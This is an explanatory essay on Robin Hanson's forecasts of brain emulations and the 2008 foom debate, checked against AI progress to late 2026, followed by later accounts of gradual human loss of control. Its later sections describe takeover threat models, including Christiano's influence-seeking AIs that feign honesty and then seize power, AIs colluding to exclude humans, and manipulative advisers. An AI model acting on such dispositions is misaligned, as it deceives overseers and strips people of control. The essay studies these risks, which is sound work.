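He argued that if many agents could attack one another, they would spend vast amounts of energy on defence and deterrence. They would also race to seize the universe unless a central system of property rights divided it up. A future that could have been full of "happy, safe agents having complex fun" would mostly go to waste.

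Yudkowsky borrowed from Hanson to describe this race. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) asks how interstellar colonists would behave if only competition controlled them. Whatever aims they start with, the colonists at the frontier will descend from those who spread fastest. Suppose one group spends a tenth of each solar system's resources on sending out new settlers and founds two more colonies from each one. Another spends nine-tenths and founds eighteen. After five rounds, the first group's latest generation has 32 colonies and the second's has about 1.9 million. The second group has used up nearly everything it found, and any group that holds back for the sake of a better life falls behind.

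Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes a frontier that selects for settlers who put almost everything they find into further expansion, so they stay poor in a universe full of resources. Yudkowsky accepted that writing about such a future didn't mean Hanson approved of it.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom had argued that competition could do more damage than this, by removing whatever makes life worth living. He described two ways this could happen. Uploaded minds might replace parts of themselves with more efficient standard modules, or outsource the work those parts did, until nobody in the economy was conscious. Or the minds might stay conscious but lose play, art, love and idle conversation, because those who spent time on them would fall behind those who only worked. Humans enjoy these things partly because they helped our ancestors survive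 and reproduce, and Bostrom saw no guarantee that they would keep helping. He thought that only a singleton could reliably prevent evolution from taking this course.

Yudkowsky also worried about what owners might do in private. If anyone can run minds on a computer, a sadist can own a vast number of captives and defend them against rescue. A future without slavery or child abuse therefore needs some way to prevent people from using their computers for these things. He didn't insist on a single ruler to do this, and said that certain "stable global properties" might be enough. Many countries have outlawed slavery without sharing a government, so a ban doesn't require a single ruler. But some people still keep slaves illegally, and one owner of a very large computer could hold more captives than have ever lived on Earth.

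### Would competition remove joy?

Hanson's best answer to Bostrom is the one he gave Scott Alexander, that rest, friendship and wandering thoughts make people better at their work. Competitors therefore have a reason to keep these things as long as they are useful, but Bostrom's argument is about what happens when something else is more useful.

Hanson had another answer to the worry that AIs might not be conscious. In Lantz's paraphrase, the AI researcher Katja Grace said that a process that felt nothing and only optimized a number would be a bad replacement for someone who enjoyed what they were doing. Hanson suggested adding an experience module to every AI. He guessed that customers would pay at least 5% more for an assistant or a cook who really felt things. Grace doubted that adding feelings would be so cheap, and thought some people might prefer servants who felt nothing.

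Even if Hanson is right about the customers, they are humans, who in his forecast soon become a small part of the market. Firms that trade only with other firms may not pay extra for minds that feel. Suppose feeling slows the growth of the minds that have it by 5%, in an economy where other minds double every month, and the two kinds start in equal numbers. After two years the unfeeling minds outnumber the others by 2.3 to 1, and after ten years by 64 to 1. They gain no such lead if feeling doesn't slow growth, or if no mind can do complicated work without it. Hanson thought there was little to say about consciousness because it couldn't be physically proven. If he was right that it can't be, a civilization could lose it without anyone noticing.

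A reader of *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* thought that Hanson imagines AIs as descendants with strange values, while many people who fear AI imagine something with no values at all. The reader asked whether Hanson would welcome a future in which automated factories went on building self-driving Teslas after the last human had died. By the standard Hanson gave in his interview, he should not welcome it, because nobody in that future would be content or find life meaningful.

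### Who would choose the future's values?

A singleton that protected joy would need somebody to set it up, and Hanson had his own objections to that. In *Two Visions Of Heritage*, on 9 December 2008, he described the past as a slow accumulation of innovations, from the design of cells and minds to the habits of farming and industry. Competition had produced these innovations, which carried beliefs and values with them. He thought each generation should avoid disasters, add what it can to this inheritance and pass it on.

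In Hanson's telling of Yudkowsky's story, a small team of geniuses builds an AI that takes over the world and forever loves what the team told it to love. Yudkowsky said this didn't represent his views "even poorly." Two days later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he explained that the AI should work out what the whole human species would want after full reflection, and act on whatever had the most coherent support. The programmers should not give it their own ideals, whether libertarian or socialist. He imagined that a good superintelligence might set up better rules for the world, fade into the background and eventually disappear, though he thought he had no right to program even that into it.

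Hanson replied that this was still Yudkowsky's choice, however impartial the procedure, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who cuts a pie into equal shares when he could have taken it all. Equal shares are better, but the others might still object that they never asked him to divide the pie.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer than their language suggested. Hanson had said that we might want a singleton if we could choose which sort we got, but he objected to the war that creating one might require, and he doubted that anyone could do it. In *What Core Argument?*, he estimated that an AI which went from unimportant to world-conquering in a week would have to grow in capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might take some years to reach a critical point,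 and would then need another two to six orders of magnitude to develop nanotechnology. If Hanson was right, no small team could impose a future on the world, whether good or bad, so any protection against the race for the cosmos would have to come from agreement among many parties.

Yudkowsky's opinion of such agreements is less clear. In a comment on *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, he said he feared even a distributed takeoff because the AIs would easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal systems. AIs that can coordinate so easily should also be able to stop one another from burning the cosmic commons. So good cooperation among AIs might be the greatest danger to humans, even though the distant future would suffer most without it.

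### The facts and the morals

This dispute is partly factual. Nobody knows how much joy and consciousness handicap a mind in competition, or whether many independent powers could agree to protect them. If competition removes them, the result would be bad by Hanson's own standard, since he wants future lives to be about as content as ours. He and Yudkowsky would then agree about the outcome and disagree only about whether preventing it was worth the danger of a world with one decision-maker.

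The moral disagreement is clearest if competition produces a galaxy of contented minds who care about nothing that Yudkowsky or Hanson would recognise. Yudkowsky had told Hanson that if such a future contained nothing good, people should take almost any risk to prevent it. Hanson told Grace, in Lantz's paraphrase, that he didn't know how abstract a value had to be before it was worth insisting on. Someone might accept the loss of a favourite song if people still liked hip hop, the loss of hip hop if they still liked music, and the loss of music if they still enjoyed something difficult and impressive. He could find no principle for where to stop. Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value.

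Hanson feared that people would dislike the look of the future so much that they would agree to prevent it, and that humanity would then stay in the solar system and slowly decay. He thought that once colonists left for another star, nobody could control what all their descendants became. He would let them go anyway, even though those descendants would be very strange by our standards. Yudkowsky wanted safeguards in place before anyone left, because he didn't think a larger civilization was worth having if competition determined its purpose.

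## How has the forecast fared now that AI has come before brain emulation?

Hanson's rich retirees and evicted programmers can exist only once there are machines that can do most human work for less than humans cost. He expected those machines to be copied brains. By December 2026 nobody had copied a brain, but AI systems trained on text and code were writing most of the software at the leading AI companies. In November a language model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits the proof to Anthropic's model Claude and to Levent Alpöge. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

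### Two to four centuries

Hanson did AI research from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he returned to a conference in his old specialty, reasoning with probabilities. The demonstration that most impressed him was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges thought 26.7% of its sentences were true and 7.9% described something worth mentioning. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in the previous twenty years, and that progress had not sped up. Others who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. He kept asking experts he met the same question until 2017, and some of their answers follow.

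| Year | Expert | Field | Progress towards human level in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language | 20% |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1%, but speeding up |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10%, speeding up in the last five years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% |

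At 10% every twenty years, reaching human-level AI would take two centuries, and at 5% it would take four. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post defending *The Age of Em*, Hanson combined this range with his growth forecast. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries of ordinary AI research would take twenty doublings. He expected ems within roughly a century. Purely as an illustration, he supposed that they arrived when ordinary AI was halfway to human level. Ten doublings would then remain, and an em economy that doubled monthly would complete them in ten months, which ems would experience as at least ten centuries.

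If the world economy doubles every fifteen years, it has not quite doubled since 2012. By Hanson's estimate, ordinary AI should have moved about a twentieth of the way to human-level ability in that time. Instead, it went from describing a video correctly a quarter of the time to proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

Hanson's choice of whom to ask was part of the problem. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied his method to a larger 2016 survey of researchers, and their answers implied a wait of 36 years. The answers of those with at least twenty years in their subfield implied a wait of 142 years. Hanson had deliberately asked veterans because newcomers can't compare today with twenty years ago, but the veterans were much more pessimistic. Two-thirds of the researchers in the 2016 survey said that progress was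 speeding up, as did 44% of those who answered Hanson.

His arithmetic also leaves out how fast the inputs were growing. In his 1998 growth model, the price of computing halves every two years, which makes it about a thousand times cheaper after twenty. If a thousandfold improvement covers only 5 to 10% of the distance, the whole distance requires ten to twenty such improvements, or computing that is between 10³⁰ and 10⁶⁰ times cheaper. The human brain shows that thinking needs nothing close to that much computing. The later parts of the distance must therefore have been much shorter than the early ones, or at least have required much smaller improvements in computing.

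Hanson had considered whether a burst of investment could make AI advance faster than the rest of the economy. He imagined an opponent who proposed a million brilliant em researchers, each running a million times faster than a human, who would finish three centuries of work in a tenth of a second. He replied that they would cost as much to run as a trillion ordinary ems, so the economy would first have to grow enormously. He added that the measured rate of progress looks closer to the square root of the number of researchers, so quadrupling the researchers would only double it, and that most useful innovation happens outside formal research.

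These are good objections to human-level AI arriving in a tenth of a second, but they don't establish his conclusion that AI must advance at roughly the same pace as everything else. He knew that AI progress depended partly on hardware, and he expected hardware to improve more slowly than before, but he did not allow for companies buying vastly more of it. One reader later commented that it was past time to admit the post had aged badly.

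In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson gave a median date of 2150. The early text generator GPT-3 and the early image generator DALL-E were still making news at the time. He said he was "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years" and offered to bet on it. He had left graduate school in physics for Silicon Valley after reading about exciting AI demonstrations in 1983, and had concluded that such demonstrations come along every decade and mean little. He still thought emulations were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first.

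Machines have not yet matched most people at everything, and they leave most physical work to humans, so nobody can strictly settle that bet. But ordinary AI would now have to stall for decades for emulation to overtake it. Many other forecasters, like Hanson, expected too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with progress over the previous eighteen months. He found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated it even more. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, by a small amount.

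### Where brain emulation stands

Hanson may still be right about ems themselves. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as something that will eventually happen and is likely a few decades away, well within the century he allowed.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the first broad survey of the field in almost twenty years, estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Emulating a brain requires recording its activity, mapping its wiring and building a computer model that reproduces both. Nobody has yet recorded the whole brain of any organism at the level of single neurons. According to the key findings of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and bees, might be possible within a decade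 for a few hundred million dollars. Compared with a fruit fly, a mouse has 500 times as many neurons and a human has about a million times as many.

Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, on the cost of mapping the wiring of one mouse brain. Running twenty electron microscopes for about five years would cost $200 to $300 million. People would then have to check the computer's tracing of 70 million neurons, which would cost another $7 to $21 billion. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so if the cost of checking rose in proportion, checking one person's brain would cost between $9 trillion and $26 trillion. It won't rise that much if AI learns to do the checking, and AI is already one of the tools that have made researchers more hopeful.

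The report also identifies data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main obstacle. Computers may therefore already be cheap when the necessary data becomes available, and in that case Hanson expected ems to displace workers abruptly.

Ems could still matter if they arrived after AI. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, written some years after *The Age of Em*, Hanson put the chance that the book would be a useful guide at 80%, far above his original estimate. He argued that software beats people mainly because it runs on hardware that keeps improving, so ems running on the same hardware might take back many jobs that humans had recently lost to machines. He thought brains were more integrated and more abstract than software, which people build from separate modules that decay as more is added.

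When Hanson made his forecast, software could fairly be described as assembled from modules, but a language model learns its abilities together from a huge quantity of text. Ems would therefore have to compete with AI more like themselves than Hanson had in mind. His critics used to object that AI would follow so soon after ems that the age of em would be too short to study. People who work on emulation now tend to ask a different question about timing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo posted on LessWrong, considers whether emulations could arrive soon enough to reduce the risks of developing superintelligent AI.

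### No one has run away with the lead

Hanson's prediction that no single project would leave the rest behind has held up much better than his timeline. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research institute Epoch AI's combined score for many tests. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's five-point lead equalled roughly four months of progress at the usual pace. Eight days after Fable's release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had about the same score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, put it three points behind Fable on the index of another tester, Artificial Analysis, which a Google model had led at the end of October.

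The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and trail the leading models by some months. The leading developers are large companies that watch one another closely and need enormous amounts of capital, and nobody in the race resembles a small team with a brain in a box in a basement.

Hanson was less accurate about the kind of AI that companies would build. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen* he expected broadly capable machines to emerge as the world economy slowly collected many specific tools, and he called it "pretty crazy" to think that one team would find an insight that let its system do nearly all mental work better than every other system. No team has done this, as he expected, but a single kind of system, the large language model, now writes programs, translates, proves theorems and answers medical questions, and it has replaced most of the older specialized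 tools. Hanson had treated a sudden gain in generality and a sudden gain for one team as largely the same event, but generality came quickly and to several companies at once.

Hanson was also arguing about self-improvement, on which the evidence from inside the laboratories conflicts. On 5 November 2026 the evaluator METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It cautiously attributed most of the gain to AI's help with the research. Google DeepMind had reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes there. But at the end of November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors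 a major factor in recent gains.

Both reports can be true, since a company gains little from writing code faster if its main delay is waiting for experiments to finish. METR's estimate can also be checked against Hanson's square-root rule. If that rule holds at Anthropic, doubling the pace took the equivalent of about four times as many researchers, which is a lot of help from AI but not a foom. In a foom, the faster models would bring each doubling sooner than the last, and a single doubling can't show whether that will happen.

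Well-informed people disagree sharply about what comes next. In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that no explosion was imminent. After METR's report, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate about AI safety should depend on whether an intelligence explosion happens.

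Hanson gave a probability of less than 1% to one AI going suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He already looks right about the warning, because few inventions have come with so many. Public rankings also favour his view that no one project would pull away, but they compare only the models that companies have tested in public, and a local explosion would show up first in models that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help others to speed up. If the whole field now moves twice as fast, a four-month lead gives as much advantage as an eight-month lead used to.

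### The economy has not noticed yet

Hanson's 2008 forecast of an economy that doubles every week to every month was based on an estimate, which Econlib (2008) quotes, that the next transition would speed up growth by a factor of 60 to 250. Dividing a fifteen-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months, which is closer than the 2008 forecast to the "every few months" that he told readers of the online magazine *Return* to expect.

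The economy has not begun doubling every few months. Axios reported in November 2026 that the American economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. At that rate it doubles in about sixteen and a half years. It grew by about 1% in the quarter, whereas an economy that doubled every three months would have grown by 100%. By coincidence, 4.3% is also the growth rate that Hanson's 1998 model gives for the world economy before machine workers appear.

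AI contributed to that 1%, but partly because companies were spending so much on building it. A new data centre counts as investment even if its machines never do anyone's job. A jump in output per hour would be a better sign of machine labour, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

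Labour's share of income has moved in the direction Hanson predicted. The International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Nobody has established that AI is responsible, and the share also depends on other factors, such as profits, rents and the number of self-employed people, whose earnings it excludes. In Hanson's models, the human share collapses while economic growth accelerates dramatically, but growth has so far stayed ordinary.

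These figures count against the view that impressive AI would bring explosive growth at once. They barely test Hanson's forecast, which starts from human-level AI that is as cheap to rent as a human worker. His rapid economic doublings depend on factories that can produce workers as well as machines, and a program that proves theorems doesn't make that possible if the factory still needs electricians. Caplan's rival prediction on Bet On It, that the world economy will never double within a year whatever happens with AI, is just as untested.

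In *Return*, Hanson wrote that the time to worry is when AI's fraction of income gets high. Human workers earned far more than machines, he said, machines more than computers, and computers more than AI, whose share had "long been very low" and was rising very slowly. That share is still very low. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's account of a company filing, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of what the world produces in three months. But the share is no longer rising very slowly. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier, so it grew twelvefold.

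### What Hanson says now

The success of language models has not changed Hanson's mind about much. He returned to the subject in *AI risk, again* (Hanson, 2023) because ChatGPT had "spooked a great many" and his Twitter feed was full of people calling the release of such models irresponsible. In an essay the next month, quoted in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Panickssery, 2023), he suggested that fears about AI grow to fill the gaps in what people know about it.

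In *AI is Acceleration*, a post from February 2026, Hanson wrote that "recent events haven't actually taught us that much more about this topic." He argued that most complaints about AI are complaints about the future, which AI may only bring forward. His seven examples include falling wages but not foom. Once AIs can replace nearly all human labour, he wrote, wages should drop to what an AI needs to subsist, well below what a human needs. He advised people to insure themselves now against suddenly losing their jobs. He mentioned ems only in brackets, as another population that could grow very fast.

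Another of the seven examples is that descendants have always eventually become powerful enough to win most conflicts with their ancestors. Hanson, whom many people remember as the optimist of the 2008 debate, expects AIs to do the same, and says that humans could prevent it only by acquiring unprecedented powers over them.

When a commenter pointed out that ems still seem very far off, Hanson answered that he had made no claim about when they or human-level AI would arrive. That is a reasonable defence of the post, because its argument about wages doesn't depend on when they arrive. It is harder to accept that recent events have taught us little, since they have overturned his own estimate of how long ordinary AI would take. He has not given up on ems. In March 2026 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, published a recording of a talk he gave at its meeting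 in Puerto Rico, under the full title of his ten-year-old book.

### What still applies when the workers are AIs

The argument about copying applies to AI even better than to ems. Hanson's contract lawyer had to agree to each copy, and her pay could fall only as far as the least demanding capable em would accept. A language model's owner can start another copy without asking it, whenever the work brings in more than the computing costs, so there is no need to wait for selection to find workers with modest tastes. As with ems, how far human wages then fall depends on the returns to scale and on how closely machines can substitute for people.

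AI today is also less varied than the em economy Hanson forecast, in which selection would have started from a thousand clans, each copied from a different person. A few companies' models do most of the work that AI does, and each company decides what its model is like.

Other parts of the forecast depend on an assumption Hanson made early in *The Age of Em*, that nobody understands brains well enough to do more than tweak them. This keeps the workers recognizably human for the whole era. It also makes a foom unlikely, because ems can't redesign their own minds. But AI developers redesign their systems several times a year, increasingly with AI's help, so AI's arrival before ems has reopened the question of whether a foom is likely, which Hanson's scenario had mostly settled.

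Human psychology is the part of Hanson's em forecast that is most doubtful when applied to AI. When Caplan predicted docile ems, Hanson could ask whether the most productive people alive were docile. Nobody can answer questions about AIs by pointing to people. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) warns that modern AI differs fundamentally from brains, despite the similar vocabulary. A model trained on human writing picks up a good deal of human culture, which is why Hanson calls AIs our descendants. But his ems would have feared a poor old age and been fond of their human relatives, and he hoped that both feelings would help to keep the peace. A language model can write movingly about relatives it never had, and it is far from clear how much the writing reveals about what the model would do.

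Hanson's argument that human property would be safe has fared worse. Ems would earn wages, repay loans and save for retirement, so a law that robbed idle humans might make them fear for their own savings. Today's AIs own nothing and can't sue, so they would lose nothing if humans' property were confiscated. In 1994 Hanson advised against owning uploads like dogs, partly because he wanted them to have a stake in the same institutions as everyone else. Companies own today's AI models outright and usually replace them within about a year, so the models have no retirement to protect.

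## Do later accounts of gradual human loss of control make the same argument?

Hanson hoped that human owners would be safe because ems would also have savings to protect. Several later writers considered machine economies without such workers. Some kept Hanson's economics but dropped the ems, while others started from how companies train AI systems or why governments and markets serve ordinary people. They agree that humans could lose control of the future without a foom, but disagree about whether this requires badly aligned AI, which pursues something other than what its makers intended.

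### Hanson's economy without the ems

Most of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) concerns a single AI that becomes far more powerful than everyone else, which puts it closer to Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate. In the chapter on multipolar scenarios, though, Bostrom considered a world in which many competing powers survive the arrival of machine intelligence. He built on Hanson's argument that copying would push wages below what a human needs. Bostrom compared people with horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, because tractors and cars did their work more cheaply. People, unlike horses, own capital, and Bostrom pointed out that if they kept it, their total income would rise sharply while their wages disappeared.

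These people are in the same position as Hanson's rich retirees, and the argument doesn't require AI that disobeys its owners. Bostrom worried more than Hanson about what competition would do next. He repeated his 2004 warning that it might eliminate consciousness, leaving a hugely productive civilization with nobody in it to benefit, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. He also doubted that power would stay divided after a distributed takeoff. Copies of one mind might care so little about their individual survival that they could act together better than any army or company, and one such group might eventually rule the rest as a singleton.

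After readers questioned the remarks about an Ascended Economy in his review of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander explained the idea in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its boss wants a yacht, and its customers drive their children to football. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the boss with software and robots, raising profits each time. Then an automated fund buys it, and the company's main customers become trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without serving anyone's purposes.

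Alexander then found a problem with his own story. The first companies have to sell to people, and later ones sell to those companies, so every chain of customers should lead back to a person, as should every chain of shareholders. A steel company and a mining-robot company that traded only with each other could cut people out, but nobody would have a reason to set them up. He thought such a pair might still arise by accident, or through an accumulation of small errors. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each layer preserves 99% of the purpose of the one it serves, only 37% of the original purpose is left at the mine.

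For a while, people with shares would do extremely well, and Alexander imagined them ordering glacier water from Pluto. He worried that nobody could restrain the companies. Governments already struggle to regulate firms that people run, and a program that matched drivers with passengers, took payment in Bitcoin and rented its own computing power would have no office for the authorities to raid. Once such companies became superintelligent, people would be safe only if somebody had programmed human ethics into them. People could therefore become irrelevant to the economy even if every AI did as its owners wished, but the companies would destroy humanity only if alignment failed.

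Alexander thought something like this would follow from Hanson's assumptions if AI took the place of ems. He didn't expect it himself, because he thought an intelligence explosion would probably happen while the AI was still in the laboratory.

### Disaster in a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano thought a foom unlikely but still feared that AI would end human control. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds a world-changing AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version that already changes the world a great deal. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. A slow takeoff in this sense transforms the world sooner, because weaker AI systems cause much of the change before the powerful ones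 arrive.

A year later, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described two ways in which such a takeoff could go wrong. One arises because trial and error works only for goals that can be measured quickly. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn that way to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. As AI makes trial and error far more powerful, measurable goals displace the others. Police forces reduce reported crime, which they can do by suppressing complaints as well as by preventing crime. Companies raise profits, increasingly by manipulating customers and regulators. People notice and correct some of this, until the corrections become so complicated that only AIs trained in the same way can make them.

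There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people do get richer for a while. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". It especially undermines Hanson's picture of human shareholders, because they keep their shares and lose control anyway. When they try to use their profits to change something, their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

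Christiano's other disaster begins when training produces some AIs that seek influence for its own sake. These AIs behave well because doing so earns them more influence. If companies give more power to systems that seem honest, they select for systems that are good at seeming honest. Eventually a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disrupts many automated systems at once, when people can no longer recover without them. The influence-seeking AIs then gain more by grabbing what they can than by cooperating. Christiano called this going out with a bang, though he thought humans could also lose control quietly, for example if a general gave an order and the automated army ignored it.

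Hanson argued that machines would respect the law because each would fear being the next victim if the law collapsed. Christiano's influence-seekers respect it only until they can do better without it, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of what they would do next.

Carl Shulman, who had argued with Hanson about the million Alices, wrote in the comments on *What failure looks like* that readers were missing how the story ended. Vox had described the first scenario as human irrelevance, but Shulman thought AIs would end up controlling armed force and would expropriate humanity. Christiano agreed that he had not made the ending clear. He expected a robot takeover to follow the first, slower scenario after perhaps a year or so, which means most people might hardly notice the slow part.

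Shulman doubted that the slow part was stable. He argued that if AIs were fairly well aligned, people would use them to build better-aligned ones and undo most of the damage, but if people had lost the power to do that, they would lose nearly everything. Both of Christiano's disaster scenarios depend on people failing to solve the alignment problem, though his median forecast was that they would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

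### Who thought gradual progress was safer?

*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that people generally considered a slow takeoff safer. Its author thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end well, but not unambiguously safer. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest course was to reach AGI soon and then advance slowly. Slow progress would give researchers time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and give society time to adapt. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to state the strongest version of this case, which its authors found stronger than they had expected.

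All of these are comparisons. Someone can think a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one without thinking it is safe.

In 2016, Alexander gave the usual reasons an ascended economy might be safer: people could see trouble coming, there would be no instant explosion, and many different AIs would approach superintelligence at about the same time. But he doubted that this would help much, because the smartest things around would already be companies that nobody could regulate.

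Christiano weakened each of these reasons but rejected none. He thought fast progress made his scenarios worse, but wrote that he was "scared even if we have several years." He argued that clear warnings may never come, because if people promptly fix every small failure, they may not see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for a real solution. He also thought a world with many AIs gives an influence-seeking AI more ways to gain power.

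Separate AIs might also not stay separate. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggested that AIs could merge far more easily than human organisations can. Some countries might forbid AI-run companies to merge, but others would allow mergers in order to gain an advantage, and one AI could end up running a whole national economy before turning on everyone else.

In *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), Alexander compared gradual progress to the slope of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is still a terrible place to ski. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and would be far beyond humans within another year. Alexander and others had been calling this kind of scenario a slow takeoff.

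### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why large institutions treat ordinary people tolerably well. People deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't function without people, which protects even those who never vote or strike. This protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken both kinds of influence in the economy, culture and the state.

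In the United States, household spending is about 70% of economic output, and earnings from work, including self-employed work, are about 60%. A woman can buy a cup of coffee because she earns money by being useful to others, and the many strangers who help bring it to her do so to earn money too. If machines do the work instead, she stops earning, and companies have less reason to make what she wants. Companies adopt AI because their rivals do, and because governments tax and regulate human labour much more heavily than AI. Once people expect machines to take over a job, fewer train for it, so employers depend on the machines even sooner.

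Culture has also depended on people to pass it on. A belief that ruins those who hold it tends to disappear with them, or to lose out to the beliefs of healthier communities. Ideas that AIs write, recommend and pass on to other AIs don't depend on human survival in this way. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on the persona of Sydney, a moody and manipulative character. Users and newspapers wrote about Sydney, and their writing became training data. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but the character survived partly because language models reproduce it easily.

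Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily, and taxes on AI profits might have the same effect. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that worry, and automated surveillance could stop protests before they began.

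Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution could be relied on to correct another. If a government taxed AI companies and shared out the money, they argue, citizens would live on payments from a state that no longer needed them, so the economic problem would become a political one. Companies can also use their wealth to influence the institutions that are supposed to restrain them, as tobacco companies did for decades by shaping both the law and public opinion. And a country that refused to replace its people with AI might fall behind those that did.

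People as a whole could lose control this way even if every AI system were well aligned and did exactly what its owner asked. In the milder outcome, people get richer but have less and less influence. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

### What this adds to Hanson

Kulveit and colleagues cite Hanson's *The Age of Em* on how easily owners can copy machine workers, and they mention two of his later pieces on cultural drift. They cite a 2018 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz for the danger that machines could return people to Malthusian poverty and leave them too weak to defend their property. Hanson had published the wage argument twenty years before that paper, but they don't cite him for it, although it is the argument of his that most resembles theirs.

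Their main addition concerns politics, which Hanson said little about in 2008. In his forecast, humans lose political control mainly because ems outnumber them and think faster. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose it even if no machine ever voted, because governments would have less reason to care what voters wanted. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what the laws meant.

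The example of oil states supports only part of this. Qatar's citizens have little say in their government, but they are rich and safe, so people can lose political control without losing everything else. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so good institutions can apparently survive for at least half a century after a government stops depending as heavily on ordinary taxes. But unlike a fully automated state, Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals, courts and army.

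The argument about taxes also needs a qualification, because a tax on AI companies' profits is still a tax on humans if humans own the companies. But humans have less bargaining power as owners than as workers, since workers who resent a tax can stop working, while a data centre keeps running whoever owns it.

Kulveit and colleagues share Hanson's worry that societies are losing the feedback that once kept their cultures healthy, but their account casts doubt on his remedy, competition. They think competition between communities helped people because no community could succeed without living members. If AIs carried most of the culture, competition could favour whatever suited the AIs.

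The scenarios differ most over property, safety and the need for badly aligned AI.

| Scenario | Wages | Share of wealth | Political control | Physical safety | Values | Needs badly aligned AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em economy | Nearly all lost | Shrinks quickly | Probably lost | Uncertain | Those of the most successful ems | No |
| Many competing powers | Lost | Income soars if people keep their capital | Lost if a singleton forms without them | Uncertain | Competition may remove joy and consciousness | No |
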